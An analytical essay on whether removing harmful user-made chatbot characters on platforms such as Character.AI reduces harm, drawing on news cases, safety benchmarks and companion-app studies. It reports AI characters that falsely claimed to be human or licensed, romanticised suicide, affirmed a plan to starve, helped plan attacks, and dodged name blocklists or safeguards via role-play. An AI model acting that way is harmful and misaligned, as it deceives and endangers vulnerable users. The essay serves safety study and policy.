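# Taking down harmful user-made chatbot characters: whether removal reduces harm or moves it

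## User-made characters and what a takedown removes

Character platforms are websites and apps where users write chatbot personalities for other users to talk to. The best known, Character.AI, had more than 20 million monthly users by late 2024. Chai and JanitorAI are similar platforms. A character can be a figure from a television series, a celebrity, a travel planner, a therapist or someone the user made up. The platforms have rules about what a character can be, and they take down characters that break them.

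Critics call takedowns whack-a-mole because removed characters often reappear. Whether that is fair depends on how many of the conversations resume, since a character may return with only a tenth of its old audience. Almost nobody has measured this directly for characters. Most of the evidence comes from studies of banned accounts and closed forums on social media, and most of the rest comes from Character.AI. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, though according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) it has found a buyer that will keep the platform running.

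### How a character is made and run

A user creates a character on Character.AI by filling in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) records the form's fields and their maximum lengths in letters and spaces. The form requires a name (20) and a greeting (4,096), which normally opens each new chat. Three more text fields are optional: a tagline (50) that helps people find the character, a description (500), and a "definition" (32,000, or about 5,000 words) for backstory, manner of speech and instructions on how to respond. The creator also chooses who can use the character, which is public by default. Anyone with the link can open an unlisted character, but it does not appear in search. Only the creator can open a private character, so no other user will report it.

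Here, "character definition" means everything the author typed, including the greeting, not only the field that Character.AI calls by that name. The typical character is a name, a greeting and perhaps a line or two more. Lee and Joseph (2025) collected about three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025 for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. Only 33% had a long description, and only 4% had anything in the definition field. The 4% figure may be low, because authors can hide that field from visitors and the researchers' software collected only what visitors can see.

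Suppose an author types the name "Dr. Maren Holt" and the greeting "I'm a licensed psychiatrist. What's been troubling you?", and publishes. The character now works, because the platform supplies everything else. When a user opens a chat and answers the greeting, the platform's software assembles a prompt, the text from which a language model generates its reply. Groeneveld's *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, the Chinese version of a Character.AI post on prompt design, lists the prompt's contents, which include the character, the type of chat, the user's pinned memories, the user's own persona and the whole conversation so far. The software then adds the reply to the conversation history and assembles a new prompt when the user sends the next message. Character.AI was assembling billions of these prompts a day.

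Characters on a platform share one model or a handful of models. Chai's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for outside developers who compete to supply models, describes a submitted model as the "engine" for about 5 million user-made characters, each consisting of a name, a persona and an example conversation. On JanitorAI, a character's personality and scenario stay in force throughout the chat. JanitorAI's *The Basics* calls these "permanent tokens" (a token is a word or part of one) and advises authors to stay under 2,500.

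Kieserman and colleagues tested whether everything a character's author writes reaches the model. They made 40 copies of one character, put the sentence "I'm 21 years old" into a single field of each, and asked every copy its age. Thirty-nine replies were correct and one gave no age. In 50 more copies, they entered conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and copies with more contradictions were more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere in the text. The first result matters more to moderators because it means a 50-letter tagline can contain the forbidden part of a character, just as a long definition can.

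### How many characters there are

In March 2025 Character.AI told the magazine *Fortune* that users were creating "hundreds of thousands of new Characters" every day. Nolan (2025), *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*, prints the statement in full. At 200,000 a day, the low end of the company's phrase, users would add 73 million characters a year. Published totals are hard to reconcile with that rate. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) gives more than 10 million characters, and Kieserman and colleagues (2026) cite 18 million. Both teams took their totals from other sources.

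So the number ever created is probably well over 100 million, and the smaller totals may have been out of date when the two teams repeated them. The totals may also differ in whether they include private characters and whether they count every character ever made or only those still up.

Researchers' own collections are even smaller because of how they were gathered. Lee and Joseph took at most five characters from each of 1.27 million users. Kieserman and colleagues started from a list the platform had published and gathered 5.76 million characters from 337,863 creators, about 17 each. That list left out many popular characters that imitate real people or belong to big franchises, both of which matter a lot for takedowns. Neither team could see private characters.

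Use is far more concentrated than authorship. The median character in the larger collection had received 733 messages from all users, while the median among the 1,468 most popular was 28.8 million. A typical character in the popular group has had as much use as roughly 39,000 typical characters in the larger collection, so the number of characters a platform removes is almost useless as a measure of how much conversation it has stopped.

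### The harms at issue

Some characters impersonate real people, including the dead. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with a Character.AI character modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. In March 2025, while his mother was suing the company, she and her lawyers found several characters on the platform using his name and photograph. Nolan reports that their automated messages included "help me". The BBC had earlier found characters that imitated two other dead teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

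Characters that glorify real killers are a second concern, and a platform has to tell them apart from violent fiction, which is common. Kieserman and colleagues coded 22% of the most popular characters as violent or abusive, many of them mafia bosses in romance plots.

Sexual characters that minors can access have drawn the most legal attention. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses Character.AI of exposing children to sexual conversation and roleplay. Kieserman and colleagues found that 63% of the popular characters they examined set up an intimate relationship with the user. Most of that is ordinary romance, and the text shows what a character's author wanted without showing what the model wrote in chats. The audience was young. Blake and colleagues found that half of the members of the platform's official Discord community were between 13 and 17. Character.AI ended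 open-ended chat for under-18s in late November 2025, but the attorney general alleges that users can get around the rule by entering a false birth date.

The same complaint objects to characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors and give minors mental health advice. Dr. Maren Holt is a character of this kind.

Many takedowns are made for reasons other than harm. *Disney Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm* (OECD, 2025) records that Character.AI removed Disney characters in 2025 after a legal letter about copyright and damage to the brand, though there were also reports of sexually exploitative behaviour toward children. Futurism described a similar removal of Harry Potter characters, some with millions of chats. The company would say only that the group had violated copyright law or its own policies. Outsiders cannot tell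 which characters in such removals were harmful and which only infringed copyright.

### Four places to intervene

A platform can act on a single reply, on a character, on an account, or on the model that serves everyone.

| The platform acts on | What it removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| A reply | One message | The character, the chat, and the user's chance to rephrase |
| A character | Its public page and further chats with it | The author's copy of the text, the author's account, the model, the demand |
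| An account | The author's access, and the account's characters if the platform deletes them too | The person, any saved text, other people's characters |
| The model, for everyone | A type of output, or a type of chat, across all characters | Every character definition, and the models of other services |

Blocking replies is the lightest measure and lets the most through. Character.AI's terms, as copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, include the notice "Your message may not meet our community guidelines and wasn't sent". Kieserman and colleagues quote Reddit users who complained that the filter blocked cuddling and kissing, and others who described explicit scenes that got through.

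A takedown goes further, deleting the character's page and its connection to the model. One can be removed without the other. After the company had acted, one of the Setzer characters still appeared in the app but produced an error message when anyone opened a chat. Copies of the character's text can also survive. The author may have drafted it elsewhere, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) reminds users that they can export their data. Strangers can keep the text too, because a public character displays its greeting to every visitor. Most characters contain little else, so anyone who had chatted with Dr. Holt could rebuild her from a screenshot.

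All this assumes that the platform acts. Kieserman and colleagues found and reported a character described as a "pedophile", which had passed the keyword filter on new characters. The character was still up several months later.

Banning an account removes every character its owner has posted, and some owners have posted dozens. It doesn't remove similar characters made by other people, and the owner can post more by returning under a new account.

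Changing the model, or the rules for using it, is the only measure on the list that users cannot undo by making a new character. It also affects every user. 404 Media described new filters, content restrictions and age checks at Character.AI, and hundreds of Reddit posts complaining that the service had become useless, with advertising among the other grievances. Users notice even changes with no safety purpose. When the company released a model called Pipsqueak 2 in 2026, conversations changed even though the characters' text had not, and PiunikaWeb (2026) found many users asking for the older models back.

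### What can follow a takedown

Suppose Character.AI removes the character Dr. Maren Holt for falsely claiming to have a medical licence. The next day, her creator uses the same greeting to make a character named "Dr. M. Holt". This is a *reupload*, which is a removed character posted again from the same or a lightly edited definition. It would still be a reupload if a fan had saved the greeting and posted the new character.

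The same week, someone who has never heard of Dr. Holt writes their own psychiatrist character, which is an *independent re-creation*. The copy and the re-creation look alike to a critic scrolling through search results. However, software that compares new text with removed text might detect the copy but not the re-creation.

*Ban evasion* is a banned person's return through another account, whatever they publish there. If the platform had also banned Dr. Holt's author, and the author had opened a second account to carry on, that would be ban evasion even if the new account published only a gardening adviser. Researchers call the banned account the parent and the later one the child. An author who was never banned and reuploads a character from the original account is not evading a ban.

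*Displacement* is a wider term, meaning that the harmful activity moves to another place, form or service because of the enforcement. The author might post Dr. Holt on JanitorAI. Her regular users might switch to another character on Character.AI that already claimed to be a therapist, which would move the harm without anyone writing a new character. It is hard to show that the enforcement caused such a change. Users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day, so a few more psychiatrist characters would have appeared that week whatever the moderators did, and counting them as displacement makes the takedown look less effective than it was.

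A takedown is meant to lower *exposure*, the number of conversations, or the time, that users spend with harmful characters. Suppose Dr. Holt had 10,000 conversations a month, and after her removal the reupload draws 2,000, the stranger's psychiatrist 1,000 and the copy on JanitorAI 500. Exposure has fallen by 65%, though counting characters would make the takedown look like a failure, because there are now three instead of one. If the three had drawn 12,000 conversations in total, exposure would have risen. A fall in exposure could also hide added harm, if the 500 conversations that moved to JanitorAI went worse there than they would have on Character.AI.

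## Removed characters that came back

There are news stories about real takedowns, but no figures like those in the Dr. Holt example. In most of the stories, a relative or a reporter finds a character and the company deletes it. Occasionally, a reporter searches again months later.

### Four cases from 2024 and 2025

Jennifer Crecente was a high-school student in Texas whose ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. On 2 October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, received a Google Alert for a Character.AI character with her name and yearbook photograph. He asked the company through its support form to delete the character, keep its data on the uploader and prevent anyone from creating another. According to Loh's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot*, he received an automatic message with a case number. Then his brother Brian, who founded the gaming site Kotaku, complained on X.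 An hour and a half later the company replied there that it had removed the character.

By then the character had taken part in 69 chats, which the Daily Dot compared with more than 20 million for popular ones. Of the five cases in this section, this is the only one in which anyone reported a penalty for the character's author. Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators* cited a report by the news site Decrypt that Character.AI had suspended the account. Later coverage mentions no second Jennifer Crecente character. But the Internet Archive kept a copy of the original's page, as Futurism's *An AI Company Published a Chatbot Based on a Murdered Woman* noted, so anyone who wanted to rebuild the character still had the description.

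A few weeks later, Character.AI removed Harry Potter characters en masse, which users noticed when characters they talked to vanished. The Futurism reporter Maggie Harrison Dupré found in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They’re Not Coming Back* that characters from *Game of Thrones*, the DC comics films and *Looney Tunes* were gone too. Warner Bros. Discovery holds film rights to all of them, but Character.AI would not tell her whether Warner had asked for the removal. The company said it would add the removed characters to its blocklist of terms it refuses in new characters.

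Most characters named "Sirius Black" had disappeared, but "Sirius Orion Black", "Husband Snape" and "Dad Snape" still worked. Some users were getting round the removal by calling Harry Potter "the boy who lived". The company seems to have used software that matched names, although it didn't describe its method. Harrison Dupré mentions no action against any character's author.

In March 2025, lawyers for Sewell Setzer's mother found characters imitating him by running a simple search in the app. Harrison Dupré's *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User* describes at least four, each made by a different user. One creator called their character a "tribute" and asked in its profile whether users could free Setzer from the platform. Character.AI deleted the characters soon after Futurism sent it the links. Nobody reported that any of the four creators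 were penalized, or that another Setzer character appeared later.

These characters are harder to excuse than the Crecente one. In October 2024, Character.AI told Loh that it used blocklists to prevent impersonation, and that same month it began defending a lawsuit over Setzer's death. Five months later, either Setzer's name was not on the blocklists or they did not catch the variations that the four creators used.

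Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Disney's September 2025 legal letter to Character.AI cited research by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, which had found grooming and sexual exploitation in chats with accounts registered to children. The letter covered Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel as well as the classic films. A Character.AI spokesperson said the company had removed the characters in response and that rights holders decide how people may use their property. Synnistry's *What Disney's Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI*, a weaker source, reports that Elsa, Darth Vader and Mickey Mouse were gone by early October but Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson were still there. That was only days after the removal, so the company may not have finished. Neither source mentions sanctions on the users who made the characters.

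### The school-shooter characters

Reporters have returned to the characters modelled on school shooters several times over 17 months, so the record on them is fuller than on any other subject. Gazetteer SF first counted them in October 2024, finding at least 16 characters of Adam Lanza, who killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and 20 of Salvador Ramos, the Uvalde gunman. After Gazetteer SF inquired, Character.AI removed characters that simulated the Sandy Hook shooting, along with others that imitated Jeffrey Epstein, Harvey Weinstein and Eva Braun. The reporter could find no character of Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014.

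Two months later, Character.AI was hosting a Rodger character. Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) describes a popular account with more than 20 characters, nearly all modeled on young murderers, including Rodger and five versions of Lanza. One of the Lanza characters had more than 27,000 chats. The reporters flagged three of the five in an email to Character.AI, which never answered but deactivated those three. It left the other two online with the rest of the collection and did not suspend the user who created them.

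This comes close to an experiment on what triggered a removal. The five characters had the same author and subject. The only known difference between the three that were removed and the two that were left up is that a reporter had named the three in an email.

In January 2025 the company told Forbes that the users behind the characters in Futurism's story had broken its terms and that the characters were gone (*Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots*, 2025). The company may therefore have made a second round of deletions after the story came out. It didn't mention suspending any users. By February, Futurism was reporting that many such characters remained, according to a summary in Best of AI's *Character.AI Says It’s Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* (2025). The platform had emailed a user registered as a 14-year-old to recommend a character based on a school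 shooting in Serbia. The company deactivated that character after an inquiry but left related ones up.

Futurism searched again in March 2026, on the day CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test of how chatbots answer people planning violence. A quick keyword search turned up characters based on Lanza, Rodger and the Columbine killers, Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, all of whom Futurism had also found in 2024. It also turned up characters based on seven other killers. One account held 24 characters of real mass killers, with their names and pictures. CNN separately found a Ramos character that used a mirror selfie he had taken. Character.AI had not responded when Futurism published.

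### Three explanations of a return

A Lanza character could be on the platform in March 2026 for three reasons. The user who made a deleted one could have reuploaded it, another user could have written a new one, or the character could have been there all along, in which case it didn't come back.

Reuploads, re-creations and characters that nobody removed are different failures. A reupload means the platform did not recognise something it had already judged. A re-creation means other people want to write about the same subject, and would do so even if the first author had left for good. A character that nobody removed provides no evidence about the effects of takedowns.

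The third explanation has the best evidence. Two of the five Lanza characters stayed up after the company deleted the other three. "Husband Snape" was still up after the Warner removal, and the "pedophile" character was still up after Kieserman and colleagues reported it.

There is also some evidence that users re-create characters. Several people made the four characters of Setzer, a dead teenager, within a short time, though no removal is known to have come between them. In 2026 Futurism found a character based on Rickard Andersson, who attacked a school in Sweden in February 2025. Someone must have written it after the deletions of December 2024, so it was a new character rather than a removed one that came back. The Rodger character that appeared between October and December 2024 may also have been new, unless the first search missed an old one.

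Nobody showed in any of these cases that an author had reposted a deleted character from the same text. The closest case is the users who wrote "the boy who lived", but nobody established whether they were the original authors. Reuploads are easy, so they probably happen often, but the press hasn't reported a confirmed one.

Reporters could often have told the three apart. Every character has its own web address, which is how Kieserman and colleagues gathered their collection. A reporter who saved the addresses of all the Lanza characters in December 2024 could have checked which ones still worked in March 2026. Those characters had probably never been removed. For a character at a new address, the reporter could have compared its greeting and its author's username with the old ones. Futurism published no such comparison, and it didn't say whether the account with 24 killers in 2026 was the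 account with more than 20 in 2024. If it was, many of the characters that supposedly returned had been on the site for all 15 months.

Two other reports are also consistent with any of the three explanations. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children, wrote that Character.AI had removed the companions named in a news article but that similar ones were "not difficult" to find. AInauten's *Character.AI Is Hosting Epstein Island Roleplays Scenarios and Ghislaine Maxwell Bots* summarises a Futurism investigation that found Epstein characters on Character.AI, which had deleted some such characters in October 2024.

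### What the news leaves out

The stories also do not show how often removed characters return, because Character.AI did not disclose the number removed in any of these cases. The closest substitute is a random sample of 3,392 characters that Kieserman and colleagues drew from their collection in 2025. When they went back to fill in missing text, 65 characters, about 2%, had become inactive. At that rate, roughly 110,000 of the 5.76 million characters in the full collection would have gone inactive within a few months.

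The researchers don't say why the 65 characters disappeared, and some creators may have deleted their own. If the platform removed only a tenth of all the characters that disappeared from it, it took down 11,000 in that time, while reporters have followed a few dozen.

Those few dozen are a bad sample because a reporter who searches for a character such as "Adam Lanza" usually writes about it only if it turns up. Gazetteer SF is unusual in having listed people it could not find. Reporters also look for notorious killers and famous victims, so a fake psychiatrist like Dr. Holt could disappear or return without anyone writing about it. Databases of AI incidents don't correct for this, because they are built from the same articles. The OECD entry on the Disney removals collects 25 articles, all about one letter.

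So the record is good evidence that Character.AI left up characters it should have caught. It can't tell anyone what share of takedowns fail.

### The argument that takedowns are futile

The whack-a-mole complaint amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Rewriting a removed character costs almost nothing.
2. The demand for it persists after the removal.
3. The new copy finds the old audience.

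If all three hold, exposure does not fall, and the platform's moderators are wasting their time.

The cases support the first premise. A working character needs only a name and a greeting, and one extra word was enough to get past the Warner removal. The people who made the shooter characters didn't alter the names at all, and used the killers' full names and photographs. The cases don't show how much harder it is to rewrite a character when its creator also loses the account, because the only suspension on record is in the Crecente case.

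The second premise is plausible for some characters and doubtful for others. Reporters found Lanza characters in October 2024, December 2024 and March 2026, so somebody still wanted to make them, or at least keep them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that banned users are turning to uncensored apps as the biggest platforms get stricter, as one would expect if demand persists despite enforcement. The premise is doubtful for the Jennifer Crecente character, whose page offered friendly advice on video games and journalism. Probably few of the people behind its 69 chats looked for a replacement with the dead girl's name.

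The argument depends on the third premise, which nobody has tested. None of the stories reports whether the users of a deleted character found another. General statistics suggest that most new characters attract few users. In Lee and Joseph's sample, 1.6% of characters drew more than 80% of all interactions, and the median character had 373. The Lanza character had 27,000 chats, so a copy that did only as well as the median would recover about 1.4% of the original's use.

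A notorious killer is not a typical character, because people search for him by name and his author may have followers. Lee and Joseph found that 2.6% of users receive more than 80% of all follows, so a popular author who keeps the account can reach many existing followers with a new copy. The company's decision to leave the Lanza author's account alone therefore looks worse than its failure to catch the last two characters.

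The platform's recommendations also affect how easily a copy finds an audience. In 2024 Character.AI's homepage suggested a Harris character with more than 157,400 chats to Futurism's test account, which was registered to a minor. It isn't clear from the coverage how the software chooses which characters to suggest. A new copy starts at a serious disadvantage if the software favours characters that are already popular, but it may reach the old audience quickly if suggestions are based on what each user has liked before.

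Only one comparison suggests that audiences may have shrunk. In 2024 Futurism found that shooter characters often had tens or even hundreds of thousands of chats, and in 2026 it wrote that some had thousands. This is weak evidence, because the counters show all chats since a character was created. Futurism didn't report when the characters were created, so the 2026 ones might just have been newer.

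A takedown prevents some conversations even if a copy of the character eventually regains the whole audience, because regaining it takes time. Suppose a character has 10,000 conversations a month, and its copy climbs steadily from zero to that level over six months. The takedown prevents about 30,000 conversations in that time, but anyone who first looked in the seventh month would conclude that it had no effect.

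### The company's reply

Character.AI gave reporters much the same answer from October 2024 to March 2025. It said that its Trust and Safety team moderates characters proactively and in response to reports, and that it keeps expanding its blocklists. In the Setzer case, it told Nolan that the aim was to stop users from creating "this type of Character".

This is a reasonable answer to the first premise. If the blocklist works, recreating a character takes more effort, and reporters can't find the successes because a character that the software refuses never gets a page. The absence of a Rodger character in October 2024 and the absence of an Adolf Hitler character may both have been successes of this kind. Gazetteer SF did, however, find a character called "Adolf_Hitler1488", though the platform filtered out most of its replies.

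The shooter series still counts against the company. Futurism had given it Lanza characters to delete in December 2024, and 15 months later a quick keyword search turned up his name among others. Moderators could have run that search at any time. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive", and in every case here except perhaps the Warner one, an outsider complained before the company acted. But reporters would seldom hear about a removal that nobody had asked for. The company could have answered its critics by saying how many characters it blocked at creation or removed before anyone reported them, but the only number in its replies was the hundreds of thousands of characters that users create every day.

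## Whether the harm lies in the character or in the model

Permanently removing a character can still fail to reduce harm, because the same model writes the replies for every other character on the platform. A user who wanted help planning an attack from an Adam Lanza character might get it from a pirate or a chemistry tutor. In that case, the takedown removed an offensive page but didn't make the help harder to get. The takedown did reduce harm if the model gave that help only because the character's definition had it play a killer.

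### A test of 16 platforms

Wei, Zhang and Tyson put 5,000 questions to characters on each of 16 platforms, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, for *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, a paper presented at a security conference in February 2026. The questions come from SALAD-Bench, a published set designed to draw out harmful answers in 16 categories, such as illegal activities, defamation and manipulation. On each platform, the researchers chose 100 popular characters and 100 random ones from the default listing. They randomly split the questions into 100 lists of 50, one for each popular character, then reshuffled them for the random characters. In total, 3,200 characters answered 160,000 questions.

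The researchers asked each question in a new chat, twice in a row because some characters start with a fixed reply whatever the user types. A program called MD-Judge then rated the two replies together from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe. A character's "unsafety score" is the share of its questions that got unsafe answers. Adult content didn't count against characters whose platform allows them to produce it.

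On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe. When the researchers put the same questions to ten general-purpose models with no character to play, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, the average was 17.7%. The general models scored close to zero on questions that invite prejudice or false beliefs, while the platforms' median was around 0.6.

The researchers checked MD-Judge by labelling 500 answers themselves. They agreed with 85% of the program's "unsafe" labels, and it flagged 88% of the answers they considered unsafe. The false alarms and missed answers nearly cancel out, so correcting for them would lower the average only to about 63%.

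Every question was an attempt to get something harmful, but someone flirting with a mafia boss character seldom asks how to commit fraud. The 65.1% therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary chats go wrong.

### Differences between platforms

The platforms' averages ran from just under 0.39 for LoveScape, the safest, to 0.8 for Joyland. Character.AI was third safest. All ten general models scored below 0.25, so even the safest platform did worse than every general model. The obvious explanation is the platforms' models and settings. Many platforms tune their models to stay in character and to allow sexual content, and Wei and colleagues suspect that this tuning weakens the models' safety training.

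The mix of characters could also explain some of the difference. Wei and colleagues tested each platform with its own characters, so a platform with more villains would score worse even on the same model. The general models weren't playing characters, and role-play is a well-known way to get a model past its safeguards. The researchers did not run the same character definitions on several models, which would be needed to separate these causes.

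The mix of characters probably can't explain the whole gap, though. Characters with humble, optimistic or diplomatic personalities had unsafe-answer rates only about 10 percentage points below their platform's average. On a platform where 65% of answers were unsafe, that means about 55% of theirs were, three times the rate of the general models.

Deleting the worst characters therefore only slightly lowers a platform's average rate of unsafe answers. Suppose a platform has 100 equally popular characters that give unsafe answers 65% of the time on average, and moderators delete the ten worst, which average 90%. The remaining characters still average about 62%.

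Changing the model could do more, and it needn't mean constant refusals. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 gave unsafe answers less than a quarter of the time, and refusals made up less than 10% of their safe answers. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a general model, that share was as high as 40%. A low refusal rate matters to a platform whose users complain whenever a filter interrupts a story.

### Differences between characters on one platform

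If only the model mattered, every character on a platform would be equally likely to give an unsafe answer, and differences between characters would be due to chance. The number of unsafe answers would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 50 tosses of a biased coin. If the chance of an unsafe answer were 65% on each of 50 questions, characters would average 32.5 unsafe answers, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.65 × 0.35), or about 3.4. Roughly 95% of them would give between 26 and 39.

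Wei and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether the real scores looked like this. The test groups characters by score, compares the number observed in each group (O) with the number the binomial distribution predicts (E), and adds up (O − E)²/E across the groups. In the example above, luck alone would put about 4 of 200 characters below 26 unsafe answers. If 20 characters were that low, this group alone would add (20 − 4)²/4 = 64 to the total, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

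On all 16 platforms, identical characters would produce such an uneven spread less than once in a thousand tries (p < 0.001). The researchers also divided the general models' answers into 100 sets of 50, as if 100 identical characters had given them. The scores for these sets did follow the binomial distribution, so the shuffling of questions didn't cause the spread.

The chi-squared test shows that characters differ, but not by how much. Other results in the paper give some idea. Villains and members of criminal groups scored more than 0.15 above their platform's average, cruel characters about 0.13 above it, and enemies of the user 0.08 above it. These differences are substantial but smaller than the gap of about 0.41 between LoveScape and Joyland. Individual characters vary more than group averages do, so this comparison somewhat understates the effect of the definition. Anyone could use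 the researchers' published data to calculate how much of the variation lies within platforms.

Some of the variation within a platform may also come from the platform's settings. Nine platforms had both characters that were allowed to produce adult content and characters that weren't. The adult characters scored as less safe on all nine, significantly so on five, though most of the questions had nothing to do with sex. If a platform gives adult characters different instructions or looser filters, the text their creators wrote isn't the only cause of the lower scores.

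A high score isn't always a fault. A villain character that threatens people is behaving as villains do in novels. Wei and colleagues say they don't want to eliminate all unsafe conversations, and they are more worried about criminal characters that give real-world criminal advice.

### Popular characters

Popular characters scored as less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, and reached about 0.1 on some. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make popular characters less appealing, which would give companies a reason to avoid such measures.

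The number of users matters far more than this difference in safety when deciding which characters to remove. If a popular character gives unsafe answers 70% of the time and an obscure one 60%, each question to the popular one is only a sixth more likely to get an unsafe answer. But the popular one may receive thousands of times as many questions, so moderators with limited time should start with the most-used characters. The safety comparison may not extend to the millions of characters that hardly anyone uses, because its "random" characters came from the list the platform shows to visitors.

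The benefit of removal also depends on where users go next. Suppose a platform removes a character that gives unsafe answers 75% of the time, and all its users switch to an average character on the same platform, at 65%. They would get 13% fewer unsafe answers. If the platform instead left every character up and improved its model until its average rate of unsafe answers matched LoveScape's, unsafe answers would fall by 40% for everyone.

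### Predicting which characters are unsafe

Wei and colleagues also built a classifier, a program that predicts from a character's profile whether it will be unsafe. A language model first read each character's name, tags, description and opening scenario, then labelled its age, gender, race, appearance, occupation, personality, setting and relationship to the user, as well as whether it liked the user and whether it was a victim of something. The researchers added the character's popularity and whether it could produce adult content. They then trained six kinds of classifier to separate characters at least one standard deviation above the average unsafety score from those below the average.

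The best classifier had an F1 of 0.81. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged characters that are really unsafe, with recall (R), the share of unsafe characters that get flagged, as 2PR/(P + R). A classifier with 81% precision and 81% recall has an F1 of 0.81, but so does one with 70% precision and 96% recall, which wrongly flags many more safe characters.

The classifier would probably do worse on a working platform. The researchers left out characters between the average and one standard deviation above it, which are the hardest to classify, and a new character has no popularity yet. The classifiers were also worse at predicting particular harms, with a best F1 of 0.75 for security threats and 0.56 for defamation.

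A profile can also be misleading. Harrison Dupré describes Character.AI characters whose profiles advertised "suicide prevention" but whose role-plays romanticised suicide. One called "Angel to Dead" discouraged a tester from contacting a suicide hotline. A moderator who read only the profiles might have approved these characters. The platform's safeguards for conversations about suicide also failed to catch the replies.

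So the classifier is better used to select characters for review than to delete them automatically. Wei and colleagues propose using it for specific warnings, search filters and advice to character authors as they write.

### Harm without a user-made character

Testing a chatbot with single questions can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a language model play nine high-risk users, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. The simulated users went through 25 risky scenarios, each up to 15 turns long, on the companion app Replika. The researchers then repeated the test on Character.AI. GPT-5 labelled each reply as harmful or harmless, and its labels matched human labels in 87% of the 250 exchanges the researchers checked.

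Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were labelled harmful, compared with 35.7% of the 1,586 on Character.AI. The problem on both apps was mostly excessive agreement. When simulated users on Character.AI announced a risky intention, 60.3% of the supportive replies they got were harmful. The gap between the two apps doesn't prove that user-made characters are more dangerous, because the apps also run different models.

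Replika is a useful comparison because it typically gives each user one companion and has no public library of characters to take down, but 26.6% of its replies to the simulated users with eating disorders were still harmful. When one user planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika replied that it would support the plan "no matter what". Graphika's *Character Flaws* documents user-made "anorexia coaches", but a platform could delete all of them and still have a model that encourages people to starve themselves.

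Tests of violent requests support the same conclusion. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Killer Apps*, a test it ran with CNN. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, testers posing as 13-year-old boys tried ten chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika, and eight regularly helped plan attacks. CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026) specify that those eight helped in more than half of the tests, giving information such as where to buy weapons and the layouts of schools.

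Most of the ten, including ChatGPT and Gemini, are general assistants that answer without a user-made character. ASIS International reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Because no killer characters were involved, differences that large must come from the models and the companies' safeguards.

Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, including one in which it suggested physically assaulting a politician. A character's personality may have contributed, but seven cases are too few to tell. Gizmodo also thought the test was limited in scope and statistical rigour.

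### When to use a takedown, a safeguard or both

A character's name, picture and greeting come from its author, and users see them before the model writes anything. Safety training and reply filters don't change them, so only taking down or editing the character can remove harm in them. When the harm is in the replies and other characters would give much the same ones, the platform has to change the model or filter its output. If the character's definition makes the replies worse, the platform also has to edit or take down the character.

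This assumes the platform controls its model. Character.AI does, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* lists the AI models among the assets the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, is buying for over $32 million. Some other platforms let users choose the model, which makes a safeguard easier to avoid.

A *killer character*, such as one of Adam Lanza, calls for both taking down the character and fixing the model. A takedown removes the name and photograph, which glorify a murderer and can hurt the victims' families even if the model's replies are harmless. But it won't stop a teenager from getting help with an attack. In Wei and colleagues' test, the typical platform gave unsafe answers to about 80% of questions about illegal activities, and most of the characters answering were not famous murderers. If Character.AI could do only one thing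 to reduce the risk of an attack, it should fix the model.

With a *false therapist*, the harm can come from the model as well as the character. Taking down Dr. Maren Holt removes the greeting in which she claims to be a licensed psychiatrist, but a model can make up such claims by itself. The copies that Kieserman and colleagues tested sometimes gave ages that appeared nowhere in their definitions, and ParentsTogether Action (2025) found Character.AI characters that told child accounts they were real humans and fabricated evidence for it. A character with no licence in its definition might therefore still claim to have one when a user asks.

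Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* describes a test of five therapist characters on Character.AI, several of which encouraged negative attitudes toward medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice. Deleting those five would leave many others. Forbidding the whole model from claiming a licence and improving how it handles mental health crises would protect users of all of them, including characters that moderators haven't found. The platform should still take down Dr. Holt, because her greeting would make the false claim even if the model no longer did.

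A character that impersonates a private person should be taken down. The Jennifer Crecente character offered friendly advice about video games, so a filter for dangerous replies would have had nothing to block. A rule against playing real people wouldn't help much either, because a model can't reliably distinguish an unknown teenager's name from an invented one. Someone who knew her had to point out that she was real. The character's 69 chats are a poor measure of the harm, because her father objected to the page itself.

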